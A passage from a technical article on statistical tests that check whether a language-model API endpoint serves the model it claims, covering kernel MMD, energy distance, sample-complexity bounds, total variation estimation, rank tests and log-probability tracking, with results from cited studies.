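Here *u* and *v* are the two embeddings, and ‖*u* − *v*‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The score is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls as the distance grows. The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly it falls.

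If the bandwidth σ is close to zero, every pair of different answers scores about 0, as with the one-hot kernel. If it is huge, every pair scores about 1. The estimated MMD shrinks towards zero in both cases. Gretton and colleagues compromise by setting σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, so a pair at the median distance scores 0.61 and a pair twice as far apart scores 0.14. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, describe this rule as a safe choice in many circumstances, although theory does little to explain why. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) calls it the most common practice, but also studies ways of choosing a kernel to increase the test's power.

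If the prompts cover many topics, the tester should set the bandwidth to the median distance between answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the long distances between topics inflate the bandwidth, and the kernel gives nearly all same-prompt pairs a similarity close to 1.

The last steps are to compute the MMD and then recompute it a few thousand times, each time after shuffling the labels among the answers to each prompt. Shuffling the labels does not change the pooled distances, so the bandwidth stays the same, and the test is valid even though the bandwidth comes from the data.

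Embedding the texts weakens the guarantee. A Gaussian kernel on embeddings is still characteristic for the texts themselves if different texts always get different embeddings, but this is not guaranteed. For example, a model that cuts off long inputs gives the same embedding to two answers that differ only after the cutoff. An MMD of zero then shows that the embeddings have the same distribution, but the distributions of the texts could still differ.

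### Energy distance and trained classifiers

The energy distance avoids the choice of a bandwidth. Let *X* and *X′* be two random embedded answers from one endpoint, and *Y* and *Y′* two from the other. The energy distance is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

This is the MMD formula with negative distance as the similarity score. Like the Gaussian MMD, it is zero only when the two sets of embeddings have the same distribution.

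The energy distance can detect differences that a comparison of averages misses. Suppose endpoint A always writes 100 words, while endpoint B writes 50 words half the time and 150 words the other half. A kernel that multiplies two word counts compares only average length. Its average score is 10,000 within A, within B and across the two, so its MMD is zero. For the energy distance, an answer from A and one from B always differ by 50 words, two answers from A by none, and two from B by 50 on average, which gives 2 × 50 − 0 − 50 = 50.

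A tester can also learn from the data which differences to look for. In a classifier two-sample test, the tester labels each answer with its endpoint, trains a classifier on some of the answers to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the endpoints have the same output distribution, the classifier can only guess. Suppose there are 50 held-out answers and a coin toss decided which endpoint each came from. Guessing would get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time, so 32 correct predictions are enough to reject at the 0.05 level. The tester can use any classifier. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026), for example, trains an off-the-shelf one to distinguish real labels from labels generated by the model under study.

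This approach uses up samples, because the answers used for training cannot also be used as evidence. The classifier also determines which differences count, and it may pick up a trivial one, such as a missing space at the start of every answer. However, in Zhou and colleagues' experiments on three real data streams, one of them from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, monitors that learned which differences to look for detected changes sooner than fixed monitors with the same rate of false alarms.

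Nearest-neighbor tests need neither training nor a bandwidth. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbor. With 20 points on each side, the count would average 20 × 19/39, or about 9.7, by chance. A much higher count suggests that the two groups occupy different regions. The test was competitive with the Gaussian MMD in the paper's experiments on simulated data and on detecting machine-written text and false statements, which did not include pairs of endpoints.

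### When only the tone differs

Embeddings appeal to testers who want to ignore wording. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of two medical answers that make the same recommendation, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Compared character by character, they match at only one position, where both have a space.

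Suppose that one endpoint gives this advice bluntly and the other adds a sentence of sympathy. A hospital that extracts only the recommendation would want a test that is unaffected by the sympathy, but a hospital that shows the text to patients might care about it a great deal. An embedding suits neither hospital well because it mixes content, tone and length in one list of numbers, so a rejection does not show which of them differed. The first hospital should extract the recommendation and compare that. The second could score each answer for warmth, by hand or with a classifier, and run the test on the scores. If the extra sentence matters only because the hospital pays by the token, comparing word counts is enough.

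### Studies that compare models by their embedded answers

Rauba and colleagues built a test for any change to a language model system, including a different prompt or a different model. The tester draws the same number of answers before and after the change and embeds them. The tester then computes two sets of cosine similarities, which measure how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. One set compares the original answers with each other, and the other compares original answers with new ones. The test statistic is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distributions of the two sets differ. To get a p-value, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the before and after groups and recalculates the statistic. Shuffling the similarities directly would be invalid because each answer contributes to many of them, so they are not independent.

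In one experiment, the researchers put a healthcare question to nine models, with and without an instruction to act in a certain role. For GPT-4, the four medical roles caused no significant change, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a referee for a machine learning conference) did. In another, they gave several models the same prompt and compared their answers with GPT-4's. Only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 differed significantly. Gao and colleagues' character test, by contrast, told almost every pair of different models apart. The studies used different prompts and sample sizes, so their results don't allow a clean comparison of the two methods, but they are consistent with the methods' different aims. Rauba and colleagues stress that a failure to reject means only that the test found no shift in the chosen similarity score.

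Embeddings can also be used to map many models at once. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) embed each model's answers to a fixed list of questions and average the embeddings for each question. Each model is then represented by a table with one row per question, and the distance between two models is the distance between their tables. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, uses these distances to place each model as a point on a map with a few dimensions.

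They tried this on 50 copies of Llama 2 7B, each fine-tuned on 500 question-answer pairs. For half of the copies, the pairs included some questions about politics and government, which stood in for sensitive data. A simple classifier could predict from the map which copies these were. Asking ten questions about politics worked about as well as asking 50 on unrelated topics. In a second experiment with 58 public models, a model's nearest neighbor on the map predicted its toxicity better than its known relatives did, given enough questions. Both experiments used a single answer per question.

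The map records only average embeddings, so two endpoints whose answers have the same average, like A and B with their word counts, would land in the same place however differently they behaved. Helm and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a distance between whole distributions might be needed, which would take more computation.

*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) uses the map to test whether agents change over time. The agents were 99 simulated members of the US Congress, all running Ministral 8B, each with access to a real member's tweets up to a cutoff date. For two cutoff dates a year from 2018 to 2024, Bridgeford and Helm collected 25 answers from each agent to 100 questions on public health, 100 on general politics and 100 on candy and chocolate. The test statistic is the distance an agent moves on the map between two dates,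 and the tester shuffles that agent's answers between the dates to get a p-value. A second test, for groups of agents, uses the energy distance between the groups' positions.

The largest shifts on public health questions clustered around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic (rank correlation 0.51, p = 0.014). The candy questions showed no such pattern (0.01, p = 0.956). The underlying model never changed, so the test was detecting the new tweets.

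In simulations, the test for single agents had a false positive rate of 5% to 10% instead of the intended 5%, because shuffling an agent's answers also altered the map used to judge them. Bridgeford and Helm corrected this by building the map from half of the answers and testing on the other half. The correction reduced power from 91% to 78% with 20 answers per question, but by only about 3.5 percentage points with 50.

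The same simulations show that averaging across questions can hide a small change in one of them. The uncorrected test detected a modest shift 93% of the time when it affected all 20 questions, but only 8% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate, when it affected one. Making the shift on that question about 4.5 times as large raised the detection rate to 92%.

### Fixing the embedding model in advance

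The choice of embedding model can change whether a test finds a significant difference. Rauba and colleagues repeated their role experiment with four embedding models. Telling the system to act as a doctor had no significant effect under OpenAI's Ada model, but it did under Jasper, Stella and Kalm (p < 0.001). The comedian role followed the same pattern. Effect sizes don't resolve the disagreement, because each embedding model has its own scale and amount of noise. The doctor role's effect size was 0.21 under Ada and only 0.03 to 0.07 under the other three.

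The distance measure matters too. Rauba and colleagues describe their significance results as consistent across six measures, but in their figures all four medical roles were insignificant under the Jensen-Shannon divergence and significant under all three versions of the energy distance. Scores based on shared words and phrases, which need no embedding, gave different results again. The nurse role had a significant effect with one such score, BLEU, but not with Ada.

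Rankings vary less across embedding models than test verdicts do. The "child" role caused the largest change under all four embedding models. Bridgeford and Helm likewise found almost identical patterns of change with four embedding models (rank correlation above 0.99). An embedding-based comparison is therefore more trustworthy when used to rank several endpoints by their distance from a reference than when used to declare one endpoint different at the 0.05 level.

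A tester who tries several embedding models and reports the smallest p-value will raise too many false alarms. With four independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Tests on the same answers are correlated, so the true figure would usually be lower, but still above 5%. The tester should choose the embedding model and its version, the kernel, the bandwidth rule, the prompts and the number of answers before collecting any data from the suspect endpoint. A tester who wants to use several embedding models can divide the significance threshold by the number of models, as Gao and colleagues did for their three sets of prompts.

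Pilot data from the reference model can guide the choice of kernel and embedding. The tester can compare the model with itself to check the false alarm rate, then with copies altered in ways that matter for the intended use. If wrong answers matter, the pilot should include some, because an embedding that gives "Paris" and "Lyon" nearly identical vectors will miss them. It is also safer to use an embedding model whose weights the tester can store, because a hosted service may change without notice, and a change between two rounds of testing could look like a change in the model under study. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since embedding 100 million tokens cost between $2 and $13 at OpenAI's prices in January 2025.

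## How many queries are needed in principle

The MMD test caught some altered models with 250 samples and missed others. Theorists have worked out how many samples are needed to catch any change above a chosen size. They usually measure size by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under two distributions. An event is any property that an answer either has or lacks, such as "is 37" or "contains a spelling mistake".

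In the earlier example, endpoints A and B both return 42 in 60% of their answers, and otherwise A returns 37 and B returns 73. The event "is 37" has a probability of 40% for A and 0% for B, and no event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.4. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, (0.4 + 0.4)/2. The two endpoints' pass rates on any automatic check of the answers to this prompt can therefore differ by at most 40 percentage points. If a coin toss decides which endpoint replies, someone who knows both distributions exactly can name the endpoint from a single answer 70% of the time, because the best possible success rate is (1 + distance)/2.

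### One prompt and a fixed list of answers

Suppose a prompt has *k* possible answers, and the tester has to distinguish two cases: the distributions are equal, or they are at least ε apart. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the number of samples required from each endpoint is, up to a constant factor,

$$\max\left(\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{k^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right)$$

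"Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions" (Chan et al., 2014) gives a test that distinguishes two identical distributions over n possible answers from two whose ℓ1 distance is at least ε. The number of samples it needs from each model is proportional to the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2)/ε², and the paper proves that no test can manage with substantially fewer. For 100 possible answers and ε = 0.1, the two expressions are 464 and 1,000, so the test needs on the order of 1,000 samples from each model.

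The constant factor in the number of queries can matter. Suppose one endpoint gives all 100 answers equally often, while the other gives half of them 20% more often and half 20% less often. The total variation distance is 0.1, and an ordinary chi-squared test needs about 2,000 answers from each side to detect it 80% of the time at the 0.05 level. The permitted error rate matters less. Chan and colleagues required a correct verdict only two-thirds of the time, but *Optimal Closeness Testing of Discrete Distributions Made (Complex) Simple* (Canonne and Sun, 2022) gives the formula for any failure rate. In this example, lowering the failure rate from 5% to 1% increases the number of queries needed by about a quarter.

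The test of Chan and colleagues shows where the square root comes from. If an answer appears *X* times in one set and *Y* times in the other, it contributes

$$\frac{(X-Y)^2-X-Y}{X+Y}$$

to the statistic. An answer that appears only once in total contributes 0. One that appears twice on the same side contributes 1, and one that appears once on each side contributes −1. If the distributions are equal, these cancel out on average. All the evidence therefore comes from repeated answers. When *k* answers are equally likely, repeats start to appear after about √*k* samples, just as two people in a group of 23 probably share one of 365 birthdays.

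The *k*<sup>2/3</sup> expression comes from a harder case, in which both endpoints usually give answers from the same common set and otherwise give rare answers, each from its own large set. Repeats among the common answers add noise, and the rare answers that would reveal the difference seldom repeat. With a million possible answers and ε = 0.1, this case raises the requirement from 100,000 samples to about 215,000.

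Estimating the distance usually takes more samples than testing for equality. The simplest method is to measure how often each answer appears on each side and add up the absolute differences. This takes about *k*/ε² samples, or 10,000 in the example with 100 answers. *Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) gives an estimator that does as well with *N* samples as the simple method does with *N* ln *N*. That would cut the 10,000 to about 1,400, and no estimator can do much better.

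For a fixed ε, the number of queries needed grows as *k*<sup>2/3</sup> for an equality test and as *k*/log *k* for estimating the distance, where *k* is the number of possible answers, so the gap between the two tasks widens as *k* grows. With a million answers, these expressions equal 10,000 and about 72,000. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports that if a test must also accept distributions that are close but not equal, the number of queries it needs rises from the first rate towards the second as the permitted difference grows.

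### Why whole texts are harder

A text is also one answer from a list, but the list is very long. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* binary digits, so the square root in the formula becomes 2<sup>*n*/2</sup>. For *n* = 50 that is about 33 million samples, even if the tester knows the reference distribution exactly. If both distributions are unknown, the *k*<sup>2/3</sup> expression applies and gives about 11 billion. A language model with 20 plausible tokens at each of 50 positions has 20<sup>50</sup> possible texts, and the square root of that is about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup>.

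Suppose the reference model writes every 50-digit string with equal probability, while the endpoint writes only a secret, random half of them, also with equal probability. The distance is 0.5, which is very large. But until a string repeats, both sets of samples are just lists of different random strings, and repeats are rare until the tester has roughly 10^25 samples.

Assuming that the texts come from a simple generator does not necessarily reduce the number of samples needed. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) studies strings produced by finite-state machines, which have limited memory. Its test discards very long strings, which such machines rarely produce, but the number of samples it needs still grows with the number of possible strings that remain.

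### Continuing a text from any point

A language model writes one token at a time, so a tester may be able to choose the beginning of a text and ask the model for the next token. Each call draws one token from a short list. This access, called prefix sampling, requires an endpoint that will continue any text as if the model had written it. Endpoints that accept only complete chat messages do not offer it.

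Prefix sampling helps because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the tester can estimate these, the total variation distance follows from

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)\right]$$

where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the two models give to text *x*. The tester samples texts from the first model, scores each one and averages the scores. With endpoints A and B, the answer 42 scores 0 because both give it equally often, and 37 scores 1 because B never gives it. The average is again 0.4.

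*Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) applies this approach to binary strings. To estimate a token's probability, the method keeps sampling at that point until the token has appeared a set number of times. Rare tokens would take too long, so the method first mixes a little uniform randomness into one of the distributions. It needs about *n*³/ε⁵ calls. This improves on *n*⁵/ε⁵ but is still about 12 billion calls for *n* = 50 and ε = 0.1.

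*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of calls much further and extends the analysis to endpoints that return probabilities. In its formulas, *n* is the length of the text in tokens and *K* is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point. The table gives the number of calls for *n* = 50, *K* = 20 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

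| What a call returns | Calls that suffice | Example | Calls that any method needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | *n*²*K*/ε² | 5,000,000 | *nK*/ε² | 100,000 |
| Noisy probabilities, with σ = 0.019 | (*n* + *n*²σ²)/ε² | 5,100 | (*n* + *n*σ²)/ε² | 5,000 |
| Exact probabilities | *n*/ε² | 5,000 | *n*/ε² | 5,000 |

The value *K* = 20 applies to an endpoint that samples only from the 20 most likely tokens, a setting the developer of the Qwen models recommends. If an endpoint can return any of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, the first figure rises to about 32 billion.

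### How the proofs work

With exact probabilities, the averaging formula above needs about 1/ε² texts, with *n* calls per model for each text to look up its tokens' probabilities. The proof by Price and colleagues also gives the constants. To be within 0.1 of the true distance at least 90% of the time, a tester needs 150 texts and 22,500 calls, instead of the 5,000 in the table.

The proof that no method can do better by more than a constant factor uses pairs of models that are hard to compare. Every text begins with a label, followed by a path of tokens that the tester doesn't know in advance. For some labels the two models differ, but only at the last token of the path. To learn whether the models differ for one label, the tester has to follow its path token by token, which takes about *n* calls. The distance between the models is the share of labels for which they differ, and estimating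 a share to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels.

When a call returns only a sampled token, the tester has to estimate each probability by repeating the call, and the errors compound when the estimates are multiplied along the text. If each of 50 estimates is off by 10% in a random direction, the product is typically off by about 70%. Keeping the error of the product near ε takes about *nK*/ε² repeats at every position. With *n* positions and 1/ε² texts, the total would be *n*²*K*/ε⁴, or 500 million in the example.

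Price and colleagues remove a factor of 1/ε² from the number of queries with multilevel Monte Carlo. They score many texts roughly, with few repeats. On a smaller number of texts, they measure how much the score changes when they double the repeats. They continue this way, doubling the repeats and using fewer texts each time. The changes get smaller at each level, so fewer texts are enough to average them, and this offsets the extra queries per text. They also sample texts from both models instead of one and use a score that always lies between 0 and 1, so they don't need to mix in uniform randomness.

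The noisy case covers endpoints whose reported probabilities vary from call to call, and σ² measures that variation relative to the true probabilities. Setting σ = 0 gives the exact case. One sampled token can be treated as a very crude estimate of all the probabilities, with σ² just below *K*, which leads back to the sampling case.

The lower limit for sampling comes from another artificial pair of models, which write the same filler token almost all the time. Each position has a 1 in *n* chance of holding an informative token, and everything after that token is filler. The tester needs about *n* calls to see one informative token and, by a result of Jiao and colleagues, about *K*/(ε² log *K*) such tokens to estimate the distance.

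This leaves a gap of a factor of *n* between the best known method and the proven minimum, which in the example are 5 million and 100,000 calls. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the number actually needed. Adar (2025) proved in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* that, for binary strings, estimating the probability of a single string to within a factor of 1 ± ε takes about *n*²/ε² calls. A method that matched the proven minimum would therefore have to estimate the distance without knowing the probability of even one text that precisely.

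### Two serving engines with the same weights

Price and colleagues applied their estimator to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models to many users at once. Both ran identical weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, on the researchers' own hardware. Each generated 512 replies of 500 tokens to a request for a story about a robot learning to paint, sampling from the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The estimated distance was 0.586, so someone who knew both distributions could correctly identify which program generated a given story about 79% of the time.

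Half of this distance comes from small differences that add up. Where both programs could produce a token, their probabilities for it typically differed by about 5%. If such differences are independent, over 500 tokens they change the probability of the whole story by a factor of about three. The other half comes from the 20-token cutoff. When two tokens are nearly tied for twentieth place, one program may include a token that the other excludes, and a story that uses that token there has zero probability under the second program. With a cutoff of 5 tokens the distance was 0.86, and with 100 it was 0.45.

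The estimate also varied with the prompt, from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story, and with the number of requests the programs processed together. Recalculating the probabilities of the same stories in batches of 256 and 1,024 instead of 512 gave estimates of 0.363 and 0.423. A total variation distance for long texts therefore means little unless the length, cutoff, prompt and serving conditions are also reported. With enough samples, an equality test would find a difference between the two programs even though their weights are identical.

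How a tester obtains the probabilities also matters. Both programs have an interface that scores a finished text, but it runs different code from the one that generates text. It gave a probability of zero to 37% of the stories that SGLang itself had written. Price and colleagues avoided this by forcing each program to write the story again, token by token, and recording the probabilities. A customer can't normally do that through a commercial endpoint.

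Repeated calls can separate real differences from noise. Another experiment compared several routines for computing attention, a central step in a language model's calculations. Two of these were the same routine under different names, and the estimated distance between them kept shrinking as the number of averaged calls grew, until it was no larger than the distance between a routine and itself. For a pair of different routines, the estimate settled at a positive value.

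The multilevel technique helped only modestly in these experiments because noise was low. It needed up to about 1.3 times fewer calls than the best fixed number of repeats. Access to exact probabilities made a much larger difference. On an artificial pair of models with a known distance, sampled tokens required about 600 times as many calls as exact probabilities for an error of 0.05. With the two serving programs, a simple estimate from sampled tokens fell far short of 0.586 even after 250,000 draws per story. A typical story contains at least one token with a probability below 1 in 1,000, and 250,000 draws spread over 500 positions leave only 500 for each, too few to sample such a token reliably.

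### Why practical tests manage with hundreds of samples

These figures are for tests that must catch every possible difference of a given size. A tester who knew in advance which event has the largest gap could just count how often it occurs, which takes about 1/ε² samples (100 for ε = 0.1) regardless of text length. Nearly all of the additional samples are needed because the tester doesn't know which event to count.

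Choosing a kernel means guessing what kind of difference to look for. The Hamming kernel is suited to shifts in how often tokens appear at particular positions. If a change raises the probability of one token from 30% to 45%, counting that token in about 160 answers from each side is enough to detect the change 80% of the time. The Hamming kernel doesn't require the tester to pick a token in advance. It adds up the shifts over all positions, so several moderate shifts can reveal a change with 250 samples. As Price and colleagues point out, a tester who takes this approach gives up a theoretical guarantee of the kind they prove.

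Choosing the one-hot kernel is a different kind of guess. Chan and colleagues also have a test for the sum of squared differences in probability, which the one-hot MMD is based on. The number of samples this test needs depends on how often two answers from the same endpoint match, not on the number of possible answers. However, squaring makes small differences tiny. If two endpoints each choose evenly from 500,000 answers, with none in common, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, but the one-hot MMD is only 0.000004.

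The choice of prompt can also reduce the number of samples needed. Canonne and colleagues show that when the tester knows the reference distribution, this number depends on that distribution excluding its rarest answers, not on everything the model could write. A prompt with five plausible answers requires only about 220 samples for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, even if the model occasionally returns something else.

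## Tests that get more out of each query

The MMD test only compares answers with each other. A tester can learn more from each call by scoring the answer with the reference model's weights, by reading the log-probabilities that some endpoints return with it, or by choosing a prompt whose answer changes when the model changes even slightly.

### Ranking each answer with the reference model

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but the tester must run the reference model, so the test works only for open-weight models. If the endpoint serves the reference model, its answer is one more sample from that model. The endpoint's answer is then equally likely to land in any of the 101 positions when the tester sorts it with 100 reference answers by any score. Over many prompts, its positions should spread evenly from lowest to highest.

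In the experiments, each test uses 100 prompts. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the endpoint, generates 100 answers with the reference model at the same settings, and scores all 101 with the reference model. The whole test takes 100 paid calls and 10,000 answers generated on the tester's own hardware.

The score is the log-rank. At each position in a text, the reference model ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least likely. The log-rank is the average of the natural logarithms of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. An answer whose tokens rank first, first and fourth scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3, or 0.46. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and unusual wording raises the score.

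Short answers often have the same score, so the test breaks ties at random. If *a* of the *m* reference answers score lower than the endpoint's answer and *b* score the same, the randomized rank is

$$r=\frac{a+U\,b}{m}$$

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the endpoint's answer scores 0, along with 30 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is a random number between 0 and 0.3. *API-TAIL*, which used the test as a baseline, replaced the formula with (*a* + *U*(*b* + 1))/(*m* + 1), which counts the endpoint's own answer among the ties. This makes the rank exactly uniform under the null hypothesis. With 100 reference answers the two formulas differ by less than 0.01, but with four they can differ by up to 0.2.

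The last step is the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far the *n* ranks are from an even spread. With the ranks sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is

$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

The fraction inside the brackets is where the *i*-th smallest rank would lie if the ranks were evenly spaced. Suppose five prompts give the ranks 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.95. Evenly spaced ranks would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the statistic is 0.58. Under the null hypothesis, five ranks give a value above about 0.44 only 5% of the time, so the tester rejects the hypothesis. All five ranks are above 0.5, so the endpoint's wording is less typical of the reference model than the reference model's own answers are. A lower temperature would push the ranks towards 0 instead.

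An ideal score would give every text a different value, so that any change in the output distribution would change the distribution of scores. But under the log-rank, a two-token answer with ranks 1 and 4 scores the same as one with ranks 2 and 2, because ln 1 + ln 4 = 2 ln 2, so the test would miss a change that only replaced one of these answers with the other. Zhu and colleagues chose the log-rank after trying five scores, including a text's log-probability and its average rank without the logarithm. The log-rank was the best at separating an original model's answers from those of altered versions.

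### What the ranks add

The table compares the rank test with the MMD test at the same budget of 100 paid calls. As in the earlier comparison, each score is the test's power averaged over providers that send anywhere from none to all of their requests to the altered model. The last column shows a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two sides' log-rank scores directly, without ranking each answer against others to the same prompt.

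| Change | Rank test | MMD | Scores without ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B, hidden instructions | 0.86–0.89 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.85–0.87 |
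| Mistral 7B, hidden instructions | 0.89–0.90 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.87 |

The rank test clearly beats the other tests at detecting 4-bit copies of Gemma. Its advantage is smaller for Mistral and practically zero for Llama. No test detects the 8-bit copies reliably. Comparing the first and last columns shows that ranking adds little against hidden instructions, which change the wording so much that the raw scores reveal them almost as well. Quantization shifts the scores only slightly, and differences between prompts probably hide the shift unless the tester compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

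The results were similar on programming and math questions. The rank test beat the MMD test in six of the eight comparisons where either could detect a difference, and lost on two coding comparisons, 4-bit Gemma and 8-bit Llama. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank test scored higher than the other two tests in every case and detected the change within the first pass through the fine-tuning data. It was also the most powerful test when one of five small open-weight models replaced another.

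On live services, the rank test mostly agreed with the MMD test. Both rejected two providers' Llama endpoints in at least 94% of trials. The rank test was less sensitive than the MMD test to differences in formatting and hardware. Its rejection rate was only 19% for the Hugging Face endpoint that left out the first space, and 6% to 9% for identical weights on a different graphics processor.

Providers that send only some requests to another model remain hard to detect. When *API-TAIL* required the rank test to tolerate honest providers' settings, the test did no better than the MMD test. With 200 requests, it never detected a provider that sent 10% of them to another model. Zhu and colleagues have not tried the test against a provider that knows how it works.

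### A rank test without the weights

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) adapts the rank test to closed models by taking the reference answers from the developer's official endpoint. Its test, LINEUP, audits a reseller in the middle of a conversation. At each audited turn, the tester sends the conversation so far to the official endpoint four times, then ranks the reseller's reply among the four answers using a classifier trained to recognize the claimed model's writing. A low rank means the reply resembles the claimed model's writing less than the official answers do. The reference answers have to continue the same conversation because earlier turns influence a model's style.

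Four references give weak evidence about a single reply, since an honest reply ranks last among the five replies one time in five. Tian shows that with *m* references, a test of one turn at the 0.05 level has power of at most 0.05 × (*m* + 1), which is 25% for four references. The tester therefore combines the ranks from several turns with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. Four ranks of 0.1 give 18.4, above the threshold of 15.5 for four turns, although none would be significant alone.

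Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with six pairs of claimed model and substitute. After four audited turns, the test detected 81% of the sessions in which a cheaper model had replaced the claimed one, and it flagged 5.6% of the sessions with no substitution. The 16 official calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. A variant that used an MMD on text embeddings instead of the ranks detected every substitution, so the choice of reference mattered more than the choice of statistic.

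### Reading log-probabilities

A sampled token gives little information about its own probability. If an update raises a token's probability from 30% to 31%, a tester who counts sampled tokens needs about 33,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the endpoint returns log-probabilities, the tester can see the change directly, as a move from −1.204 to −1.171. However, log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that outputs vary between repeated runs at temperature 0. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the reported log-probabilities fluctuated around stable averages.

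Their method, log-probability tracking, treats each reply as a noisy measurement. The tester sends a one-letter prompt to both endpoints, or to the same endpoint at two different times, and asks for a single token of output with its log-probabilities. In the experiments the tester repeats this ten times per side. The replies list only the most likely tokens, so a token may appear in some replies and not in others. The tester fills each gap with the lowest value in that reply, since the missing value cannot be higher. The next step is to average each token's log-probability over the replies from each side. If *ā*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ and *ā*ᵢ⁽²⁾ are the two averages for token *i*, and there are *K* tokens in all, the statistic is

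$$S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, *S* is (0.03 + 0.10)/2 = 0.065. To check whether this is more than noise, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sides many times and recomputes *S* each time, as in the card-shuffling test.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change a test can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of any model by four methods, each in steps from tiny to large: ordinary fine-tuning, with 1 to 512 training steps of one example each; LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones; deleting weights; and adding random noise to them. The training examples are real conversations with GPT-4, so the altered models still write like ordinary chatbots and are hard to tell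 from the originals. The 290 altered models in the earlier comparison came from applying TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 on this benchmark, compared with 0.88 for the algebra questions and 0.67 for the MMD test. The confidence intervals for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking's lead is uncertain. Tracking was much more sensitive to deleted weights, though. It reliably detected the loss of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions needed a loss of one in 16. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step did.

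The methods differ much more in price than in score. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking a model hourly costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so a test with ten replies per side takes twenty hours to collect its data. Longer prompts hardly help, since the longest one in the trials, at 33 tokens, scored only about 0.01 higher than a single letter.

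Chauvin and colleagues had no record of real changes to the 189 live endpoints to check their results against, so they set a strict rule. They compared each 24 hourly replies with the next 24 and reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the weights to stay the same. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. In one case the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of an update to the software that converts tokens into text. The test would flag a new model in the same way, and it does not identify the cause.

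The method works only on the 23% of endpoints that returned log-probabilities, which included all of xAI's available models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. Providers can also make tracking harder without removing log-probabilities. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though an hourly request would still cost less than $2 a year. A provider that wanted to hide changes could recognize the one-letter requests and return stored replies from the old model. Checking a single token also misses changes that affect only later text, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

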